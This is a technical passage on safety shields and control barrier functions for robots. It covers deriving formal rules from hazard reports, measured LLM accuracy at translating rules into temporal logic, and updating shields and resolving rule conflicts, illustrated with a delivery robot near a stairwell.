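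Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state that the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera image, $z_t$. They use recent values of the error $\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$ to set a radius $r$, up to a fixed maximum, and judge the next action by the worst value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le r}V(z)$$

On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they delayed the camera images by ten frames, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. The extra search raised the computing time per decision from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which was still fast enough for the arm.

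Both ACoFi and Cao and Bansal's filter adjust themselves with a rule that keeps the long-run share of errors close to a target $\alpha$. After $T$ steps, the share can differ from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how fast the filter adapts. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, which makes the bound $17/T$. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds on the real arm, the share of errors could be as high as 37%, even before allowing for the maximum radius. An error here means that a prediction was off by more than the filter had allowed for, and the bound does not limit how many of those errors lead to accidents.

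Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It becomes more cautious only after the camera has shown that a prediction was wrong. For the delivery robot, the first wrong prediction would come at B, as the floor carried it towards the stairs.

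## Turning a reported hazard into a rule a machine can check

A learned filter can work from a photograph of the unwanted outcome, but a formal shield or a barrier function needs a written condition, which someone has to derive from an incident report such as "robot found at the bottom of the stairs, stairwell cover missing".

The engineer starts with the harm, which here is the fall, because the missing cover matters only in making a fall possible. The rule must then use variables that the system can observe while it runs. The delivery robot can measure its position, but it has no sensor for the cover or the slope of the floor. The rule "Stay out while the cover is off" therefore cannot work until someone fits a sensor or sets a flag by hand, but a rule about positions can work immediately.

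### Three wordings of one rule

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, $\square$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The rules "never enter X" and "never enter B" become $\square\neg X$ and $\square\neg B$. "Never use the corridor" is harder to translate because S and G are also on the corridor. If it means "never make the whole trip from S through A and B to G", a robot that falls down the stairs halfway has not broken the rule. The engineer probably means "never enter A or B".

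| | Never enter X | Never enter B | Never enter A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves blocked | A to B | A to B | S to A and A to B |
| The map still has B always leading to G | Blocks nothing | Still works | Still works |
| The floor at A also slopes towards B, but the map omits this | The robot can fall | The robot can fall | Still works |
| The map shows another way into X, which the engineer overlooked | Still works | The robot can fall | The robot can fall |
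| The cover is back | The corridor reopens once someone updates the map | Someone must withdraw the rule | Someone must withdraw the rule |

With a correct map, the rules about X and B block the same move, so using both blocks nothing extra. Each rule also covers a mistake that the other doesn't.

The corridor rule forbids more, including any errand that ends at A, but it may disrupt deliveries less. Under the other two rules, the trained policy goes back and forth between S and A. Under the corridor rule, the shield sends it from S to C. Both routes from C to G took four moves during training, so training favored neither. If the policy moves to D next, it completes the detour, but if it returns to S, it goes back and forth between S and C.

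### Scope and expiry

Suppose staff fit a sensor to the cover, and the engineer limits the rule to times when the cover is off:

$$\square(\text{off}\rightarrow\neg B)$$

This can block as much as the unconditional rule. The backward computation includes the possibility that someone removes the cover while the robot is on its way to B, so the shield blocks the move from A to B even when the cover is on. To reopen the corridor, the engineer has to add an assumption to the model that nobody removes the cover during a crossing, and staff have to make sure nobody does.

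The engineer could instead restrict only the departure from A, with $\bigcirc$ meaning "at the next step":

$$\square\bigl((A\wedge\text{off})\rightarrow\bigcirc\neg B\bigr)$$

This opens the corridor whenever the cover is on, but it accepts the risk that the cover comes off during the crossing.

A rule set to expire on Friday reopens the corridor that day, whether or not the cover is back. It is safer to use the date to trigger an inspection and keep the rule active until someone confirms that the cover is in place.

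### What each form can express

A typed constraint is a form with fixed fields. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses six fields for laboratory robots: the type of constraint, the substances or objects, the condition, the actions it applies to, the severity and the response. For hydrochloric acid, the written rule "do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" becomes a chemical incompatibility constraint between the two substances. It applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and the response is to block the action. Such a form is easy to fill in and check, but it can only describe the kinds of hazards its designers anticipated.

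Temporal logic can also express order. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) lists common patterns, including "avoid", "avoid until" and "react to an event". "Avoid until" can express a rule for a temporary hazard, such as "stay out of B until the cover is back". A shield needs a weaker version of "until" than the standard one, which requires the cover to come back eventually, something the robot cannot bring about. The weaker version allows the cover to stay off forever, as long as the robot stays out. Both versions stop applying permanently the first time the cover returns, so they give no protection if someone removes it again.

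Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, give a rule for a car's automatic transmission:

$$\square_{[0,12]}\bigl(\text{speed}>45\rightarrow\Diamond_{[1,4]}(\text{rpm}<2700)\bigr)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "at some time", and the brackets give intervals in seconds. In words, the requirement is that for the next 12 seconds, whenever the speed is above 45 metres per second, the engine speed should "remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". But the formula is satisfied if the engine speed drops below 2700 rpm for a single moment between one and four seconds later, so it does not require the engine speed to remain below that limit.

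If the right number for a rule is unknown, the engineer can leave it as a parameter and fit it to recorded trajectories, as *Video2STL* (2026) does. Fitting a number to data doesn't provide a formal guarantee, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes about thresholds set by testing.

Geometric zones suit continuous motion. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) encloses a robot's gripper and each object around it in ellipsoids, keeps the gripper's ellipsoid from touching the others, and triggers an emergency stop if no action can keep them apart. A zone can restrict where a machine goes but not the order of events, though it can be combined with a speed limit. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) interpret "be extra careful near stairs" as a rule that the robot breaks only if it is both too close and too fast.

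### Translating written rules with language models

Schön and colleagues tested how well language models turn instructions into temporal logic. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The three test sets contained 678 robot errands, 1,992 sentences whose formulas had structures absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover.

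| Translator | Errands | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The classifier builds each formula from fixed options, so its output is always valid temporal logic. But one in five of its formulas for the errands had the wrong meaning, so passing a syntax check is weak evidence that a rule is right. The large models did best, but they run in a data centre. The classifier took about a second per errand or rover command on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that fits on a robot.

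Many errors begin in the instruction itself. Fang and colleagues distinguish vague requirements, which leave out a time, a number or a condition, from ambiguous ones, which have several plausible meanings. Their system, ClarifySTL, prompts the user to clarify both kinds before it translates the instruction into STL. When ten people with STL experience provided the clarifications, 67% and 71% of the resulting formulas were correct on two benchmarks, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system, which did not request clarification.

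Asking questions helps only if the questions are good. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 generate their own questions. All five became more accurate on one benchmark and less accurate on the other. The models detected ambiguity with only 43% to 59% accuracy, compared with about 72% for computer science students with brief training.

Even a clarified requirement can go wrong in translation. In Fang and colleagues' main example, the user explains that a 30-second period begins when a signal first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

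$$\Diamond_{[10,150]}(x_1>0.2)\rightarrow\square_{[0,30]}(x_2<0.5)$$

By the definitions of STL, this starts the 30 seconds at time zero, before the signal has had a chance to exceed anything.

With typed constraints, the condition is the hardest field to get right. Yang and colleagues tested their best translator on rules from an unfamiliar source. It scored 79 out of 100 for identifying which actions a rule applied to, on a measure that penalizes both missed and spurious actions, but it matched the human annotators' condition exactly in only 23% of cases.

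Feng and colleagues had better results with a simpler form containing only the rule type, the object, a distance and two speed limits. GPT-4o filled it in correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and returned a clarification request in the other eight. The remaining problem was finding the object in the camera image. An earlier method often made exclusion zones too large, and in 45% of simulated runs with an exclusion zone, the robot ran out of time because the zone blocked its way. Feng and colleagues cut this to 5% by tracing the object's outline more accurately.

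### Rules from camera images

A robot can also propose rules from what it sees. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model lists safe and unsafe regions in the camera image using four relations (on, near, around and between). A wet-floor sign, for example, makes the area around it unsafe. A second model finds the sign in the image, and a depth camera places the region on a grid of the floor. The filter treats a grid cell as safe if a large enough share of the observations of it were safe, then turns the result into a barrier function.

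In their experiments, this prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about the scene. The guarantee assumes that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe, so the delivery robot would have to recognise the open stairwell before reaching B.

### Having people check the rule

An engineer's approval of a formula is weak evidence that it is correct. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They were especially poor at spotting bad rules because they tended to approve whatever they saw.

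Showing reviewers what a rule does probably helps. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of behaviour from a formula, so that users can spot a mismatch and revise the formula. Its developers found it useful even for people trained in logic, although they did not measure the benefit. For the delivery robot, a list of blocked moves would serve the same purpose. A reviewer might easily approve $\square(\text{off}\rightarrow\neg B)$ but would notice that the list includes the move from A to B with the cover on.

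A model can also check translations by working in both directions. Schön and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reword instructions for their training data, then used a separate call to translate each new version into a formula. They kept the 7,488 of 7,780 rewordings whose formula still matched the original. This catches inconsistency, but not a misreading the model makes both times.

### Replaying old journeys

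Before activating a rule, an engineer can run it on recorded trips and count how many accidents it would have prevented and how many harmless trips it would have blocked. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots crossed B 1,000 times before anyone reported the missing cover, and 20 of those crossings ended in a fall. The floor was wet on 200 of the crossings, including 16 that ended in a fall. Another 150 trips went only as far as A, to collect parcels.

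| Rule | Falls prevented | Harmless trips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter X, with the old map | 0 | 0 |
| Never enter B when the floor is wet | 16 | 184 |
| Never enter B | 20 | 980 |
| Never enter A or B | 20 | 1,130 |

The wet-floor rule blocks about 12 harmless crossings for each fall it prevents. Extending it to dry floors prevents four more falls but blocks another 796 harmless crossings, or 199 for each additional fall prevented. That is probably worth it above a staircase that people use, especially as there is a detour. The corridor rule blocks 150 more trips without preventing any more falls, so its only advantages are the extra margin and its possible effect on the policy's route.

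A rule that catches all 20 falls in a test may still miss a substantial share of other falls. If falls are independent, a rule that misses 14% of them has about a 5% chance of catching all 20. When there have been few or no accidents, the engineer has to construct test cases. Yang and colleagues wrote 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Rules compiled from human annotators' labels caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and raised false alarms in 4 of the safe ones, while rules from a fine-tuned language model caught 41 and raised false alarms in 7. The human-labelled rules missed the other 16 unsafe scenarios because the form had no suitable type for their hazards, such as reactions that give off heat.

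The engineer should also check that the rule blocks the right move. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote specifications for programs that contained errors. A correct specification should reject such a program, but many did so for reasons unrelated to the error, and only a third to a half of the syntactically valid specifications were correct. Similarly, a rule that stops the robot at S because of a mistyped position would get a perfect score for preventing falls.

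Replay cannot show what happens after the first block, because the recorded robot went on to B. To see that the shielded robot goes back and forth between S and A, the engineer has to run the policy and the shield together in a simulator.

Finally, a program should search the model for dead ends, states where the active rules together allow no action. If an existing rule forbids robots from returning to S with an undelivered parcel, adding "never enter B" leaves a loaded robot at A with nowhere to go. The backward computation finds this dead end and also blocks the move from S to A, but it cannot help a robot that is already at A when the rule takes effect.

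### Activation and versions

A new rule can start by only logging the actions it would have blocked. LabGuard allows this through its response field, which sets whether a rule logs a violation, modifies the action or blocks it. When the hazard is an open stairwell, it makes more sense to block B at once and test a narrower rule while the robots take the detour.

Each version of the rule needs a record of the original report, the formula, the test results, the person who approved it, and its start and expiry conditions. *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026) keeps a versioned store of this kind for rules that operators edit during a run. The record should also identify the version of the map, because what "never enter X" blocks depends on it. If an engineer restores last month's map to fix another problem, the rule may no longer block the corridor, even though its text hasn't changed.

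## Rebuilding a formal shield when a rule is added or removed

When a rule changes, a formal shield needs a new table of allowed actions. For the delivery robot's nine positions, a program can simply rerun the backward computation. Rerunning it for a large model can take minutes or hours, and until it finishes, the operator has to stop the fleet or run it under the old rules.

An engineer could avoid the wait by computing a shield for every combination of rules in advance, but $n$ rules have $2^n$ combinations, so 20 rules would need about a million shields. Practical methods fall between these extremes and reuse earlier results. How much they can reuse depends on whether the engineer is adding or removing a rule.

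### Restarting from the old safe region

Adding a rule can only shrink the safe region. If the robot can keep the old rules and the new one forever from some state, it can certainly keep the old ones from there, so every state in the new region was already in the old region. The backward computation can therefore start from the old region $W$ instead of the whole map. With $K_{\text{new}}$ for the states that do not violate the new rule, it computes

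$$Y_0=W\cap K_{\text{new}},\qquad Y_{i+1}=Y_i\cap\mathrm{CPre}(Y_i)$$

until the set stops changing. If the new rule forbids certain moves instead of certain states, the program first deletes those moves from the model.

The result is the same region a full computation would find. No pass can remove a state from the true region, because the robot always has an action that keeps it inside that region. When the passes stop, every remaining state obeys all the rules and has an action that stays among the remaining states, so none of them is dangerous. The stage-by-stage method of Cano and colleagues uses the same principle when it solves for position before speed.

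Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, proved the corresponding result for continuous motion. If the forbidden zone grows, a computation that starts from the old value function converges to the exact new one. The reduction in computation can be small, though. When they enlarged the forbidden zone for a simple vehicle moving along a line, reusing the old function took 109 steps, compared with 115 from scratch. When they instead strengthened the disturbances acting on the vehicle, reuse took 112 steps, compared with 311. For a ten-variable drone model that became heavier and met stronger wind, reuse cut the time from 3.7 hours to 2.8, which is still far too long to wait in mid-flight.

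The shield also can't be used until the last pass finishes, because the shrinking set may still contain states from which the robot can no longer avoid breaking the new rule.

### Combining one shield per rule

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do most of the work before deployment. A program computes a separate maximally permissive shield, called an atomic shield, for each individual rule, so $n$ rules need only $n$ shields. When a particular set of rules comes into force, the program combines their shields in two steps:

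1. In each state, keep only the actions that all the active shields allow. For two rules, this gives $\nabla_1(s)\cap\nabla_2(s)$.
2. Remove the dead ends. If a state has no actions left, delete it and block every action that could lead to it. Repeat until every remaining state has an action.

Suppose rule 1, "never enter X", is in force and the delivery robot is at S. The operator adds rule 2, "never move back into S", because other robots have started loading there. B and X are excluded immediately because they are already outside the safe region for rule 1. The table shows the allowed moves from the other positions.

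| Position | Rule 1 alone | Rule 2 alone | Both rules | After removing dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A or C | A or C | A or C | C |
| A | S | B | None | Deleted |
| C | S or D | D | D | D |
| D | C or E | C or E | C or E | C or E |
| E | D or F | D or F | D or F | D or F |
| F | E or G | E or G | E or G | E or G |

Each rule alone leaves the robot a way out of A, but together they leave none. The program therefore deletes A and blocks the move from S to A. The robot can still move from S to C, so the process stops.

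Here the extra rule happens to help the trained policy. The policy proposes A, the shield sends the robot to C, and the only allowed move from C is to D. From D, the policy completes the detour instead of going back and forth between S and A.

The main theorem in Corsi and colleagues' paper is that a controller that never runs out of actions obeys both rules if and only if it always chooses actions that both atomic shields allow. A controller that uses only those actions obeys each shield and therefore each rule. Conversely, if a controller obeys both rules, each shield must already allow everything it does, because each shield is maximally permissive for its own rule. Keeping only the actions that both shields allow therefore excludes no acceptable controller, and removing dead ends then leaves the maximally permissive shield for the two rules together.

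The proof would fail if an atomic shield blocked more moves than necessary. If the stored shield for rule 1 also blocked the move from S to C, the combination would leave only the move to A. Removing A would then leave the robot stuck at S, even though the detour satisfies both rules.

Dead-end removal runs the ordinary backward computation on a smaller problem. The program redirects all blocked actions to a single artificial unsafe state and can then ignore them. Corsi and colleagues say their method is fast because this leaves fewer transitions to check in each pass and usually reduces the number of passes.

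*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) applies a similar idea to a wider class of rules, including some that require progress. Its tool solves each new rule separately, combines the resulting strategy template with the stored ones, and recomputes only if they conflict. On more than 1,400 test games with rules arriving one at a time, it averaged 91 milliseconds, compared with 208 for the best solver that started again after each addition. When all the rules were known from the start, it was slower, averaging 60 milliseconds to 47, so the advantage came from reuse. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses such templates in shields that also enforce progress.

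Shields that allow some risk do not combine so easily, because each score assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, and the safest behaviour for one hazard may be the most dangerous for another. Even with a single hazard, merging two of the shields that Heck and colleagues study can push the risk over the limit, as in the example of the two rooms.

A library of atomic shields is most useful when the same rules are repeatedly added and removed. The library has no shield for an entirely new hazard. The program can compute one and add it, but restarting from the old region is often simpler because it doesn't require a separate shield for the new rule.

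### Removing a rule

Removing a rule can enlarge the safe region, but a computation that only deletes states cannot add any back. If it starts from the old region, the shield stays safe but keeps blocking actions that no remaining rule forbids.

The program can instead grow the region by adding any state where the remaining rules allow an action that is certain to lead into the region. Suppose both rules are in force and the engineer withdraws rule 1 without changing the map. Under rule 2 alone, all nine positions are safe, because even a robot at the bottom of the stairs never moves back into S. But starting from the old region, the program cannot add A, B or X, because A leads only to B, B might lead to X, and X leads nowhere else. The shield therefore keeps blocking the move from S to A.

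If someone has replaced the stairwell cover and the engineer also changes the map so that B always leads to G, the program adds B and then A to the old region, which correctly reopens the corridor. In general, growing the old region may give a result that is too cautious.

Herbert and colleagues found the same asymmetry in continuous motion. When the forbidden zone shrinks, they guarantee only that the answer is conservative, although in practice it was nearly always exact. Restarting from the old solution can also be slower than computing a new one. In their test with the vehicle on a line, restarting took 169 steps after the zone shrank, while a fresh computation took 110. However, every intermediate result is safe to use, so the shield can relax gradually while the computation continues.

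Storing the atomic shield for each rule lets the program withdraw a rule without starting afresh. If there are only two rules, it withdraws rule 1 by using the shield for rule 2 alone. With more rules, it recombines the remaining shields and removes the dead ends again. Keeping only the final table saves memory, but the program may then have to start afresh whenever someone withdraws a rule.

### A robot in unfamiliar surroundings

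Corsi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that moved like a car among obstacles it had not seen before. The shield had information only about a square area around the robot. With the coarsest grid, this area contained 400 cells, each with its own atomic rule forbidding the robot from entering. Each arrangement of obstacles corresponded to a set of active rules, so building a shield in advance for every arrangement would have required $2^{400}$ shields.

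The work before deployment, including building the model, took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. In tests on 70 random navigation problems, combining stored shields was almost always faster than recomputing the shield at every step, and up to five times faster with the finest grid. The shielded robot never collided, as the proof implies, but it sometimes got stuck.

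On average, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The model advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot moving at that pace would often have to make many moves before its new shield was ready.

Dividing the square into cells lets the library handle obstacles nobody anticipated, as long as they are places to avoid, such as the delivery robot's stairwell or a spill on the floor. A new speed limit or a rule about the order of events would need another atomic shield.

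### Handing over from the old shield to the new

A new shield can protect the robot only if the robot is inside the shield's safe region when the shield takes over. The robot keeps moving while the shield is being computed, so the check has to use the robot's position at the moment of the switch.

In Corsi and colleagues' experiment, the square moves with the robot, and new obstacles can appear at its edge. The shield treats everything outside the square as forbidden. After each move, the program assembles a new shield and checks whether it covers the robot's current state. If it does, the new shield replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old shield stays in force until a later one covers the robot's state.

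The old shield remains safe because it keeps the robot inside the old square, where all the obstacles were visible. Corsi and colleagues prove that, if the obstacles are stationary, the robot always has a safe action under this procedure. If a person walked into the old square, the old shield might direct the robot to where the person was standing.

The proof does not apply to a hazard discovered in an area that the old shield treated as safe. Suppose the delivery robot has no shield when the operator activates rule 1. If the robot is at A, the new shield covers it and takes over immediately. If it is at B, the new shield does not cover it, and continuing without a shield does not keep it off the stairs.

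Suppose rule 1 is already in force and rule 2 arrives while the robot is at A. The combined shield does not cover A, so the old shield stays in force and sends the robot back to S, where the new shield takes over. The robot therefore returns to S once after the operator issued the rule. This is probably acceptable for a loading area, but keeping the old shield in force means choosing to break the new rule for a while.

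Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, write the conditions for a handover as part of the specification. One event marks the point where the old rules stop applying, and another marks the point where the new ones start. A standard condition is that the system must never be without both:

$$\square(\neg\text{OldStopped}\vee\text{NewStarted})$$

The switch from the old controller to the new one must also happen eventually. In one example from Zudaire and colleagues, a drone is carrying packages when its operator adds a destination and changes the delivery requirements. The drone could be anywhere in its old plan when the update arrives, so the program computes a controller that can take over from any point in that plan. The old delivery obligations lapse at the switch unless the operator adds a condition to preserve them. The researchers tested their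 system on real and simulated drones.

It may be safer to switch only in certain states. In *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, Macktoobian and Wonham (2022) let the engineer designate these states, then work backwards from them to determine whether the system is guaranteed to reach one in a finite number of steps. For the delivery robot at A under rule 1, S is such a state and is one move away.

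Rules that depend on past actions need extra care. The hot-water tank described earlier has to keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. If a new shield started with no record of the last change, it might let the valve move again too soon.

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for tasks that an agent must complete. Its program evaluates old tasks from the beginning of the run and a new task from the moment it arrives. The program stores an automaton for each task and updates the automaton's state after every step. When a new task arrives, the program builds only the new automaton, combines it with the stored ones in their current states, and determines whether the agent can still complete all the tasks.

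Storing the automata saved a lot of time. In one test, the agent received a new task at every step, with an hour of computing time in total. The program that stored the automata added all 30 tasks, at an average of 9 seconds each, while a version that rebuilt the old automata added only 19, at 155 seconds each. In the two largest versions of another test, neither program added any tasks within the hour.

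### Checking only the next decisions

Online shielding uses the current rules to analyse the states that the robot could reach in the near future, so it does not need a complete table. The addition or removal of a rule takes effect at the next analysis.

The difficulty is finding time for the analysis. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a service robot travelling down a corridor. The robot does not have to choose a direction until it reaches the end, so the shield can evaluate the choices there while the robot is travelling. If other robots are moving nearby, the analysis has to include every position they might have reached by then. The shield then scores each choice by its risk over a fixed horizon, as other probabilistic shields do.

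*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured computing time in a two-player version of Snake. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every analysis finished within a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest analysis took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds. An earlier shield, computed in advance for a similar game, took about six hours with a horizon of only 10 steps.

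In one of their results, a policy that had trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games on its own and 913 with an online shield added afterwards. With the shield, it never lost through a collision. Collisions were not a newly discovered hazard, however, because they had already reduced the policy's reward during training.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot needs a safe way to wait if it reaches a decision point before the analysis finishes. If it must decide at every step, it has almost no time to compute and far more possible futures to examine.

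An online shield can also miss a dead end if its horizon is too short. Suppose rules 1 and 2 are both in force, the delivery robot is at S, and its shield tolerates no risk but looks only two moves ahead. The robot could go to A and then B without breaking either rule, so the shield allows the move to A. From A, however, moving to S breaks rule 2 immediately, and moving to B could lead to X on the next move. The shield would have detected this danger from S if it had looked three moves ahead. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, but no fixed horizon is long enough for every model.

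## When safety rules conflict

Suppose the delivery robot is at A under rule 1, "never enter X", when the operator activates rule 2, "never move back into S". Moving to S breaks rule 2 and moving to B can lead to X, so no move guarantees that both rules hold. The handover procedure in the previous section keeps the old shield in force and sends the robot to S. In effect, it ranks rule 1 above rule 2, although nobody chose that ranking.

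The right response depends on how far a conflict spreads. For a robot that starts from S, the contradiction at A is harmless, because the combined shield never lets the robot reach A.

A wider conflict can leave the robot with no safe region it can reach. Suppose cleaners close D, which adds rule 3, "never enter D". From C, the robot now can't move back to S or on to D, so C is a dead end, which makes S one too. Only E, F and G stay safe, and deliveries can reach them only through D. No shield can fix this, so someone has to withdraw a rule or suspend deliveries.

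If only rules 1 and 2 are in force, the robot at A is better off. It can't keep both rules from A, but it could from S or any position on the detour. If it breaks rule 2 once by returning to S, it can keep both rules from then on.

### Controllers that work alone and block together

Control theorists met this problem in the 1980s, when they began to build one supervisor per rule instead of a single large one. Wonham and Ramadge (1988), in *Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, showed that two supervisors can block when they run together even if neither blocks alone. A supervisor blocks if it permits a run that can no longer be completed.

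Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the sets of complete runs that the two supervisors permit, and let $\overline{L}$ be the set of all opening stretches of the runs in $L$. Together, the supervisors avoid blocking if

$$\overline{L_1\cap L_2}=\overline{L_1}\cap\overline{L_2}$$

Languages (sets of runs) that satisfy this equation are called nonconflicting. The equation means that if a partial run can be completed under each supervisor separately, at least one completion is allowed under both.

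The delivery robot's run counts as complete when it ends at G or X. After the move from S to A, the supervisor for rule 1 can complete the run by returning to S and taking the detour, while the supervisor for rule 2 can complete it through B. They have no completion in common, so the opening stretch S-A belongs to the right-hand side of the equation but not to the left. Testing each supervisor separately would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires examining them together, which is the demanding step that separate supervisors were meant to avoid.

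### Two speed limits with nothing between them

Filters for continuous motion meet the same problem when two barrier conditions demand different speeds. Suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from the edge of the stairwell, where its barrier function limits it to 1.0 metre per second. A trolley is 0.9 metres behind it, approaching at 1.5 metres per second, and a second rule requires a gap of at least half a metre. If $r$ is the gap, the second barrier function is $r-0.5$, and it changes at a rate of $u-1.5$. With a rate constant of 1, the condition becomes

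$$u-1.5\ \ge\ -(r-0.5),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\ge1.1$$

The filter needs a speed of at most 1.0 and at least 1.1, so its quadratic program has no solution.

Neither rule has been broken yet, and a program without a solution doesn't always mean a collision is coming. With a rate constant of 2 in both conditions, the limits would be 2.0 and 0.7, which are compatible. Here, though, the larger constant only delays the conflict. The robot has 1.0 metre to spare in front and 0.4 behind, and the trolley uses up this room at 1.5 metres per second. If the trolley doesn't slow down and the robot can only drive straight, the conflict returns after 0.43 seconds, and one of the rules is broken within 0.93 seconds whatever the robot does.

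### When barrier functions are compatible

Barrier functions are compatible in a state if one action satisfies all their conditions there. Several results from 2025 and 2026 show how to establish compatibility in advance, under different assumptions.

According to *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), conditions that restrict the same direction of motion are compatible exactly when the largest lower limit is no greater than the smallest upper limit. The conditions in the trolley example fail this basic test. If the actuators can act in each direction independently, the engineer can test the directions one by one and treat the actuator limits as further bounds. When the dynamics and the safety functions are linear, a linear program can check a whole region at once and choose rate constants that make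 the conditions compatible throughout it. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of rate constants can remove.

Some pairs of limits can never conflict. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for fixed upper and lower limits on the same quantity, such as the height of a drone. Their proof requires that the upper limit be above the lower one, that the controller be able to steer each limited quantity independently, and that the actuators have no bounds. The trolley shows why the limits have to be fixed. If it were parked, the second condition would require a speed of at least −0.4, which is compatible with a maximum of 1.0. The trolley's speed adds 1.5 to that minimum, raising it to 1.1, which is above the maximum.

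The method in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2025) accounts for the bounds on real actuators. It checks the rules at the corners of a region, then uses further tests, such as whether one action works at every corner, to extend the result to every state in between. These tests are needed because rules that are compatible at the corners can conflict between them. In one example, the rules allow actions from 0 to about 0.6 at $x=0$ and from 3 to 7 at $x=3$, but halfway between, one rule requires an action of at most 1.36 and the other at least 1.5. In a model of three heated rooms that must stay between 25 and 30 °C, a single heater valve setting, 0.78, satisfied all six limits throughout the region. The rules may still be compatible even if every test fails.

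Another approach is to merge the conditions so that fewer can conflict. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, combine thousands of obstacles into one barrier function for a drone, using a smooth version of the minimum. The merged condition can conflict only with the rule that the propellers cannot pull downwards, and only when the combined obstacle lies exactly along the line of thrust. Harms and colleagues prove that such states take up no volume in the limit where only the most urgent obstacle counts, but they assume that nothing limits how fast the drone can turn. Near those states the drone must turn very fast, so a real drone probably has a small region where the rules conflict.

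### Conflicts in a simulated warehouse

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how much harm conflicts cause. Its filter uses each robot's type and load to determine which distance rules apply. For example, a robot carrying hazardous goods must stay 2 metres from people. A conflict is a state in which a robot could satisfy each condition separately but not all of them together. The paper proves that every loss of safety begins with a conflict if the filter doesn't overestimate how hard each robot can brake.

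They also prove that rules written for pairs of robots cannot rule out conflicts among three. Suppose two robots drive towards a third from opposite sides. The barrier function for each pair assumes that the middle robot's full braking power is available, but the middle robot can't accelerate both ways at once. All the barrier functions can therefore be positive when a collision is already unavoidable. Assuming only a fraction $\theta$ of the braking power doesn't solve this, because the problem returns in a line of $m$ robots whenever $\theta(m-1)>1$, for example with four robots and half the braking power.

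In the simulations, eight robots shared a 12-by-12-metre floor with four people who ignored them. Every 40-second episode contained a violation without the filter, compared with 20% to 40% of episodes with it. The share with the filter rose to 70% when the floor and the team were four times as large. In the scenarios that Wu and colleagues analysed, all 466 violations began within a second after a conflict, a window that covered only about 2% to 3% of the robots' time steps. The intrusions were mostly shallow, with a median depth of 10% to 17% of the required distance.

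### Finding a conflict before it matters

It is best to find conflicts before a new rule takes effect. For a formal shield, a program can combine the rules and remove every state from which the robot would eventually be forced to break one. The remaining states form the safe region. If this region contains the robot's current state, the operator can activate the rule. If it contains the usual starting points but not the current state, the operator has to wait until the robot enters the region or decide which rule it may break on the way there. If the region contains no starting points, the operator should send the rule back to the engineer.

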